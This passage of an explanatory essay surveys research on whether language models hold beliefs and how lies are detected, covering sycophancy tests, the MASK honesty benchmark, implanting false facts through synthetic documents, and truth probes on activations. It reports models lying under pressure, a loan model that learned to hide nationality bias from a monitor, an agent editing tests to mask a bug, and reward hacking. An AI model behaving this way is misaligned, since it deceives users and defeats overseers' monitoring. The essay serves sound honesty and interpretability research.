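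GPT-3.5 may have come to believe the 18 falsehoods, or it may have still disbelieved them and begun agreeing anyway. Some details favour the second explanation. According to Kelley, in *Study*, the university's own account, some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. The user had said nothing new in between, so it is hard to see what could have changed the models' beliefs each time. Four of the models also corrected all their false answers when the researchers presented these again in a new conversation, though they had made few errors to correct. This is weaker evidence, because if each conversation is a separate believer, a new conversation can't show what the old one believed.

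All seven models gave way more on obscure topics, as we'd expect if a model's knowledge helps it hold out. So even here the answers carry some information about what the model knows. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found the same pattern, with models less likely to accept a user's counterargument when their first answer had been correct. But counterarguments with more reasoning persuaded the models more often whether or not the reasoning was right, so agreement was partly a response to how the objection looked.

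Researchers can also mistake sarcasm for agreement. A person who sarcastically says "Of course, a square has five sides" is expressing the belief that it has four. When Rodriguez and colleagues used increasingly argumentative prompts instead of plain repetition, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2 per cent of its responses, but many of its replies were sarcastic. The labellers disagreed more about DeepSeek's responses than about any other model's.

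The seven models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. It is still hard to interpret a model's agreement with a claim, and another study tried to address this by first checking what the model thought. In Stuff (2026), one of the researchers explains that the model wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then judged in a separate conversation which of them were true. The researchers then challenged it with its own false statements. Models sometimes accepted a statement they had already identified as false. This shows that a model can reject a claim in one conversation and accept it in another. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* goes further and describes such models as internally recognising that the claim is false. It is unclear whether the model still held its earlier judgment when it gave way, and the same question arises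 for the best-known test of whether models lie.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital and says so is inaccurate but honest. One that believes it is Canberra and says "Sydney" to please its employer is accurate but dishonest, and a test that only grades answers can't tell these apart. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The procedure for most examples is as follows:

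1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. It might ask the model to continue a draft that already contains the falsehood, or to supply statistics for a campaign.
2. In separate conversations, they ask about the claim neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no claim, they also ask two related questions.
3. Another language model reads the replies and records what each one commits the model to.
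4. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief. If the answer under pressure contradicts them, it counts as a lie.

The paper doesn't count evasive answers as lies, nor answers from a model whose neutral replies were inconsistent. Among the ten prominent models it lists rates for, the share of answers that were lies ranged from 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

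Newer results vary more. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, gives each model an honesty score of 100 minus its percentage of lies. Scores run from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 when it reasoned first, while a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 45. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (projecttrust, 2026) reports results for seven newer models on the public examples. Most still fitted the trend towards lower honesty, but two were much more honest than it predicted and were also among the most accurate. So more capable models don't inevitably lie more, and how developers train them probably matters a good deal.

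A high honesty score doesn't necessarily mean that a model often told the truth under pressure. Scale Labs notes that evasions and missing beliefs make up 25 to 35 per cent of responses, and all of them raise the score. A model that answered neutral prompts inconsistently would score well because it would have no belief to contradict.

### Whether the neutral answer is the belief

MASK depends on the assumption that a model's neutral answer reveals its belief, and that it still has this belief when it answers under pressure. Ren and colleagues partly make the first half true by definition, because they define a belief as the answer a model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They also offer reasons to think this definition picks out something real. A model that says Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to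 Paris when asked only for the way to the capital, and larger models pass the consistency checks more often.

Consistent answers rule out guessing, and neutral questions remove the most obvious reasons to say something false, which come from the prompt. But a model trained to give a particular answer would give it to neutral questions too, as consistently as if it believed it. This matters little for questions about the poverty rate, because developers have no reason to train the model to answer them falsely, but it matters much more for questions about the model itself.

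Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether what it had said was true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This shows that GPT-4o, when asked this way, would usually say that the statements labelled as lies in MASK were false. It is less clear that GPT-4o was reporting what it had believed when it wrote them, because it only had to read its earlier statement and judge whether it was true. Another model with the same knowledge could have done this equally well.

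Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the second half of the assumption often fails. In more than a quarter of MASK's examples, the relevant fact appears only in the prompt, and MASK's researchers don't ask neutral questions because they assume the model believes what it has just read. In one example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as a lie, but the reply reads like a scene from a thriller, and a novelist isn't lying when writing a character who lies.

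To test whether models took such scenes seriously, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see each prompt in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because the question itself may have made the models more likely to judge a prompt implausible, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the prompt's writer. For MASK prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. When the researchers told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models nearly always stopped playing the role.

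A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that gives different answers under different prompts may be sincere both times. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, although strong evidence could do it. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. The two prompts should have had similar effects if Gemini had merely been following instructions, so Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed its belief about which model it was. If so, an investigator who called the answer a lie because it differed from Gemini's usual one would be wrong.

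Ren and colleagues anticipated both problems. They left out obvious role-play and prompts that offered new evidence, and for many of their examples, such as the poverty rate, neither explanation is very plausible. A request to invent statistics for a campaign gives a model no reason to change its beliefs about the real ones. But the overall percentages combine these cases with less clear ones, such as the secret service agent. They reliably measure how often a model under pressure contradicts what it says otherwise, which matters to anyone who relies on the model, but only roughly measure how often it says something it doesn't believe.

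Asking a model more questions may not reveal a lie, because if the model keeps up the lie, its further answers will fit it. With people, we look for actions that contradict their words, but a chatbot produces only words. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that act, for example by writing and running code. If an agent says that it has fixed a bug and then edits the test so that the bug won't show up, the edit is evidence that it didn't believe what it said.

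### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it said something it didn't believe. If it writes that it will tell the President the documents are safe so that he won't find out about the breach, its answer almost certainly differs from what it took to be true in the scene. Smith and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for current models, which mostly can't carry out a complicated deception without writing down the plan. But reasoning that mentions no deception is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it can leave out what influenced the answer.

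In a 2025 experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to assess loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, and the decisions remained biased in the way the training rewarded. A rejected applicant who read the summary would have found criticisms of his application but no mention of his nationality.

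One can detect such an omission by changing only the suspected cause. If a rejected application succeeds with only the nationality changed, then nationality affected the decision, even if the summary doesn't mention it. This doesn't show that the model was concealing a belief about nationality. It may have learned to write more critically about some applicants without any internal representation of the reason.

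### Implanted facts

To say that an output departs from what a model believes, researchers must, for most beliefs, first guess what the model believed. They can avoid some of this guesswork by putting a false claim into the model themselves. If the claim later affects what the model does, they know the model didn't pick it up from its ordinary training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

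The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim. The simplest is a prompt that states it. They had another AI model write 20 prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. The second method directly edits the network weights that link a subject to a particular fact, so that the model completes "the best temperature for baking a cake is" with 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The third is synthetic document finetuning. The researchers had a model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, as if cakes were baked at 450 °F. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

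If Llama says "450" afterwards, that proves little, because a model could learn to repeat the number without connecting it to anything. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three kinds of test to measure what they call belief depth, or how far an implanted claim behaves like facts the model learned in the ordinary way.

Researchers tested whether the model would use the claim in related tasks. Without mentioning the claim, they asked it to write the software for a smart oven, where the right temperature matters. They also asked it about safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

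The researchers tested whether the model would keep asserting a false claim it had been trained on when that claim was challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it led to.

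One test measured whether the model represented an implanted claim internally the way it represents known truths. It used probes trained on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, and checked whether they classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

| Method | Use in related tasks | Survival under challenge | Resemblance to known truths |
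|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing prompt | Good, except for the least plausible claims | Poor | Good on the standard probes, poor on a stricter test |
| Direct editing of weights | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, except for the least plausible claims | Good for most claims | Good on the standard probes, mixed on a stricter test |

Editing a model directly often implanted one consequence of a claim but not the others. Unlike McCarthy's advice taker, a language model has no single stored statement to replace. Its knowledge about baking includes recipes, oven settings and what a burnt cake looks like. An edit to the link between "cake" and "350" may change none of these.

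With the right prompt, a model would write software for an oven to bake cakes at 450 °F, but it often gave up the claim that this was the correct temperature when told to use common sense. An employee might treat an odd instruction from her boss the same way, following it at work but saying that cakes bake at 350 °F if asked what she really thinks. The software alone would be poor evidence of belief, because both the employee and a sincere believer would write it.

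The model trained on documents was much harder to talk out of the implanted claim. It usually stuck to the claim when told that it might be false, and in debates it often tried to persuade its opponent, citing supporting details from the documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B and had it reason before answering, it noted that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. The variety of the documents seems to have mattered. Training on paraphrases of a single description was less effective, perhaps because a model can learn to reproduce one description without learning to use the information in it.

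The stricter internal test used a smaller model, in which the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They searched for any single direction in the model's activations that separated true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones, and tested it on a claim they had left out of the search. They correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false this way. The ones they missed were plausible claims about recent events, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group. A claim about cakes is not of that kind, so they would probably have detected it.

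### Why inverse-cube gravity stayed brittle

Even synthetic documents failed to firmly implant the least plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to say that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false.

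The likely reason is that the false law conflicts with so much else the model has learned. Under an inverse-cube law, a planet nudged off a circular orbit would spiral into its star or drift away, so the solar system couldn't have lasted. The model has learned about stable orbits, tides, satellites and the length of the year from a huge amount of text, and the synthetic documents can't replace all of it. They would have to explain, for example, whether the year has a different length or why it doesn't. An unusual baking temperature conflicts mainly with recipes, so when a critic asks what is wrong with the cake claim, the model has little to draw on compared with the physics it can use against the false law of gravity.

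The model acted as if the false law were true when asked to solve a problem, but as if it knew the law was false when asked to find mistakes, so it is hard to say whether it believed the law. A physics student could show the same pattern if her teacher had told her to assume the inverse-cube law for the whole course. Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter test relied partly on features of the network that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims more like suppositions than facts. They warn against reading too much into this. The synthetic documents also used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a difference in style would make implanted claims look different inside the model even if it fully believed them.

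### Belief or its usual signs

Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on documents doesn't by itself guarantee a belief, so researchers have to check for one as they would in any other model. The most plausible implanted claims came close to passing every test, but whether passing them all would show that the model believes a claim depends on the theory of belief.

On a dispositional or interpretationist theory, believing a claim mostly consists of using it across many tasks and standing by it when challenged, at least if we leave out conscious experience. Probing the model's activations is then a useful extra test, since it may predict what the model will do in untried situations. A representationalist gives this test more weight but will want more than a resemblance. The probes show that the model's activations for "cakes bake at 450 °F" resemble its activations for true statements,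 but not that this resemblance leads the model to set the oven to 450.

Survival under challenge is also an odd sign of belief on its own. Someone who changes her mind when she hears a good argument may have believed what she said before, and on some accounts a state that evidence can't change isn't a belief at all. Slocum and colleagues measure how well entrenched a claim is. By that standard, GPT-3.5 believed only shallowly that some of the Arizona falsehoods were false, since 50 repetitions were enough to make it affirm them, but it would be strange to conclude that it had never believed they were false.

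A sceptic can make a stronger argument from how models acquire implanted claims. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mayne and colleagues trained models on documents that carried explicit warnings that their claims were false. The models still showed belief in the claims 88.6 per cent of the time on average, and the claims seemed to affect their reasoning. People sometimes remember a rumour and forget that it was debunked, but they would normally take such a warning into account. The models failed to do so for nearly every claim, even when the warnings appeared many times. This suggests that the training works largely by exposure to the claim, whatever the text says about it. The result may still be a belief, but the model didn't form it by weighing evidence.

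An implanted claim may also fail to have effects that a belief would have. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave more widely. A model that believed reward hacking was helpful might be expected not to, but training on the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. The claim about reward hacking is partly about values, unlike the claim about cakes, so this result may not apply to plain facts. It does show that a model can be trained on a claim, and perhaps repeat it in its answers, without the claim shaping what the model learns later.

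Even perfect results would not answer the sceptic's main doubt, which is whether the model has beliefs at all. Belief depth measures only whether an implanted claim behaves like other things the model has learned, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the model believes those things, it very probably also believes an implanted claim that passes every test, and the tests are good evidence of which claims it believes. If it has no beliefs, passing shows only that the implanted claim is as well established as the rest.

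## Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model that is playing a role or deferring to a user can write the same words as a sincere one. Asking more questions may not help. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that an investigator cannot prompt the model from outside the conversation, because anything she writes becomes part of what the model responds to.

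Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their real beliefs. If someone states a probability *x* for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false, her expected earnings are highest when she states her real degree of belief. But a model can't receive the money, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, and it might not care about money if it could.

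Researchers can record every number a language model computes, change any of those numbers, and restart the model in exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a brain. Several groups have therefore looked for a model's beliefs in its activations.

### Training a probe for truth

The usual tool is a linear probe, and researchers train one roughly as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, and label each one.
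2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations in one layer at the last token. Information in these models flows only forwards, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement.
3. They adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The probe receives the activations but not the text.
4. They test it on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

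Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give the standard formula. If *h* is the list of activations for a statement, *μ* the average list over the training statements and *w* the probe's weights, the probability that the statement is true is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*).

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with *h* = (3, 1), *μ* = (1, 2) and *w* = (1.5, 0.5). Then *h* − *μ* = (2, −1), so *s* = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and *p* is 0.92. In Llama-3.1-8B each list has 4,096 numbers. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

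### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements about one subject look like. The probes did fairly well. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

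But hardly any of the statements contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated some of them, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. They also trained new probes with extra help. Before facing the negated science statements, for example, a new probe had seen the original versions of those statements, along with 550 negated statements about companies. These are the results for the model's last layer:

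| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 40.8 suggests that the probe often got negated statements backwards. This would happen if it responded to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together and mostly ignored the "not".

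Later work has largely overcome this failure. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified nearly all of the first kind correctly and nearly all of the second kind incorrectly. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier built by Lennart Bürger and colleagues reached 94 per cent accuracy on clear truths and falsehoods using layer 12 of a similar model. Reading too early a layer can't explain the 2023 failures, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers. Their older model or more complicated probes might be the reason.

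### What else a probe might find

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that a probe learns to predict labels, and many properties besides truth would predict them equally well. People can only label statements they are sure are true or false, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and consistent with textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would do well on the test. Investigators would discover the difference only when they applied the probe to an unsettled claim, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage causes unemployment.

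If some labels are wrong, a probe that tracks the wrong property can even score higher than one that tracks truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which textbooks often repeat but which isn't clearly true.

Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives. For instance, they can use common misconceptions to distinguish truth from popularity, as long as the model knows the misconceptions are false. But they can't rule out every alternative this way, because the cases that would best distinguish truth from expert opinion are the ones nobody can label reliably.

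### A method without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. To remove the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, they subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

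They then trained a probe to give each text a number between 0 and 1, without telling it which answers were right. If *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ the "No" text, training minimises this quantity, called the loss, averaged over all the questions:

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]².

The first square is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second square penalises undecided outputs like this. The table shows the loss for four imaginary probes. Each cell gives the probe's number for a statement and then for its negation.

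| What the probe responds to | "Canberra is the capital" / "is not" | "Sydney is the capital" / "is not" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The opinion of people who wrongly think it's Sydney | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The absence of "not" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss rules out only the last probe. Any property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it satisfies the loss as well as truth does. Falsehood is one such property, and a probe for it would give the numbers in the second row. So even if a probe found the right direction, something else would have to determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored their probes by whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and suggested a way to identify the correct reading without labels in principle.

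Levinstein and Herrmann also give "true and commonly believed" as a property that could pass. It passes only on questions where most people are right, though many test questions are like that. If a claim is true but few people believe it, neither the claim nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the two numbers would add up to about 0 and the loss would be high.

The method also cannot measure degrees of belief. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

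Burns and colleagues' results were still promising. Across five models, their probes, trained without labels, were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. The model's activations evidently still carried information about the right answers when its output became less accurate.

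When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In one layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it was separating statements by whether they were negated, like the probe in the table's third row. They had also subtracted the averages, but their probe had an extra layer that could pick up differences that remain after this step. The other versions they tried were no more accurate.

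*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that the original results came largely from the paired texts and that the consistency requirement may have mattered little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect what the model knows.

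### Why there might be something to find

One explanation for these failures is that the models had no beliefs to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann don't think a language model must lack beliefs just because it only predicts text. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money.

They think that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, because philosophers have described environments in which natural selection wouldn't favour forming beliefs, and predicting text could be like that.

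### Four conditions and an imaginary probe

Herrmann and Levinstein later set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Suppose a probe trained on statements about capital cities gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.97.

*Accuracy* requires the probe to be right about most things the model ought to know. Our probe passes because it correctly classifies 96 per cent of new statements about capitals. The condition is there because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Someone interpreting a stranger's language similarly starts by assuming that he is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy. If training had given a model mostly false beliefs, a probe that identified them correctly would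 fail this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because it is much easier to test whether beliefs are true than whether they are reasonable.

*Coherence* requires the probe's probabilities to be consistent with each other. If it gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" 0.97, it should give "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" about 0.03 and "Australia's capital is Canberra" about 0.97. It should not give "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Lima is the capital of Peru" a higher probability than either half. If the probe gives the negated sentence 0.9, as an early-layer probe might, the researcher should try a later layer, where the probabilities may be consistent.

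*Uniformity* requires the same probe to work on other subjects. If our probe classifies only 58 per cent of statements about chemical elements correctly, it may have found something specific to places. This condition is partly for the investigator's convenience, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. A model that represented truth differently for each subject could still have beliefs, but no single direction would reveal them. Suppose more varied training data fixes this too.

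Our probe could meet these three conditions and still have found something that plays no part in what the model does, like the encyclopedia that the robot carries but never opens. In another example, from Levinstein and Herrmann, a woman forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of her uncle, who is reliably wrong. The information in her forecasts comes entirely from him, but the forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions.

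*Use* therefore requires the model's output to depend on the representation. Observation alone can't establish this. If the activations lie towards "true" whenever the model recommends Canberra, the direction may be causing the recommendation, or some earlier process may be causing both. To tell these apart, the researcher has to change the activations along that direction while keeping the prompt the same. If pushing the activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards "false" makes the model tell someone visiting parliament to go to Sydney, and a push of the same size in a random direction doesn't, the model was probably using that direction.

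Researchers can't always tell what change to expect. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If researchers push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. But a model that was trying to get the person wet would need the same belief about umbrellas, and changing it might improve the advice. As with bets, the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals.

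### Whether truth directions hold in other contexts

The best evidence that probes detect something common to different kinds of truth comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

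These probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The probes scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies, where guessing would score 0.5. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, and they conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions.

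Another possible explanation is that the model really changes its belief when it gets a message from someone with a doctorate in mathematics, in which case a truth probe should find no lie. The combined probe doesn't rule this out. Its training data labelled every switch as a lie, so it could have learned to detect when the model was deferring, whatever the model believed.

Poulis and colleagues found further limits. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there but along a different direction. Even probes trained on sums with two or three steps did much worse on them than on simple sums. The models had at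 most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check whether the models could do the sums, so some of these failures may reflect the models' ignorance rather than the probes' limits.

A truth direction can reverse within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples, wrong answers to new science questions lay towards the "true" end of the direction and right ones towards the "false" end.

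The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new one to classify answers correctly both with and without the opposite-day instruction. They then gave the model a pre-written conversation in which it gradually came to make grand claims about chakras (centres of spiritual energy in some traditions) and finally described itself as a god. The new probe still classified answers about general science correctly, but its classifications reversed on questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 78 per cent to zero on chakras.

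Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and hadn't changed its beliefs. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched with the side the model was taking. A science-fiction story about people living inside the sun, plainly presented as fiction, had very little effect. On this interpretation, the probe measures what the current character would call true. Someone who thinks characters have the beliefs could agree and say that the probe correctly measured a character's beliefs.

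### Whether truth directions affect behaviour

Researchers have been altering activations along such directions for several years. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifted activations towards the "true" end while a model was writing, to make its answers more truthful. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tests more directly whether a model uses a candidate direction. The researchers ask the model whether a factual statement is true, to be answered yes or no. They add the direction to the activations for a false statement, to see whether "No" becomes "Yes", and remove it for a true one, to see whether "Yes" becomes "No".

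Ying and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a plausible wrong one. Steering the model along specialised truth directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Both effects were small, and steering mostly changed how confident the model was, not which answer it gave the higher probability.

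So the direction that best met the uniformity condition did badly on use, though the specialised direction for sycophancy lowered the ratio even more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones influence what the model writes. If they are right, a general truth probe could be good for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on what the probe detects. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a single intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction that passes a test of use in one context may fail it in another.

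### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious goal than a truth probe. He wants a system that records what a model believes, wants and supposes from moment to moment, which he calls thought logging. For a travel assistant, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the user visits Australia's parliament.
- Judgment (0.97): the parliament is in Canberra.
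- Action: suggest a flight to Canberra.

Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model doesn't tell us what it believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. We also need to know whether the model believes a claim, wants it to be true, or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes keeping a log of these attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he lets it include any states that work like beliefs and goals, which even a thermostat can have.

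Existing methods fall well short of this. An ordinary probe tests for one thing a researcher thought of in advance, so it can't find a belief nobody expected. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of millions, are more open-ended. Researchers used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But such features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole claims. Goals are even harder to find, because training a probe for them would require examples of the model's actual goals.

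A complete log would also be endless, since anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital also believes, in a sense, that either Canberra is the capital or pigs can fly. Chalmers would limit the log to active or important thoughts.

Hilary Putnam argued that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. If the lakes and rivers on another planet contained a different liquid that looked and tasted like water, its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid, even if they were just like us inside. So even a perfect record of a model's activations might not be enough to determine what the model's beliefs are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment too, or settling for describing the beliefs in terms such as "the clear liquid around here".

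### Whether there are sentences in the network

Smith's hypothesis requires a system to have internal parts that observers can read as statements and that cause the behaviour that shows its knowledge. Suppose a model is given the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and its activations encode this statement and lie in the direction associated with true statements. An observer with suitable probes could read the activations as the claim that Canberra is the capital. If changing the activations also changed the travel advice, they would seem to meet both conditions.

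But in a truth-probe experiment, the researcher supplies the sentence and the network only judges whether it is true. The activations that the probe reads don't exist until she enters the sentence, whereas the expert system MYCIN had Rule 037 in memory whether or not anyone was using it. Chalmers distinguishes active judgments, which would be in a network's activations, from standing beliefs, which would be in its weights. Truth probes show at most that a model makes sentence-like judgments about sentences it reads, not that it stores its knowledge as sentences.

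There is some evidence about the weights from experiments on the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers disrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restored them one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the answer "Paris". Besides the last layer, a middle one mattered most. When they edited that layer so that the model said "Rome", it also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had replaced a stored sentence, one would expect the model to be able to use the new sentence in both directions. (This isn't decisive, because a system might file its sentences by subject and never look up this one under "Rome".)

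The internal states most likely to meet Smith's conditions represent information from the model's current input. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match names with countries. Together, the probes recovered claims such as "Greg lives in Italy." Such a representation is much closer to a sentence than a truth direction is, because its parts can combine in new ways.

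The network trained on Othello moves also meets both conditions, but the information researchers read from it resembled a picture of the board more than a list of sentences. A trained network can therefore contain readable parts that guide its behaviour without storing its general knowledge in sentence-like form.

### Why probes still need outputs or labels

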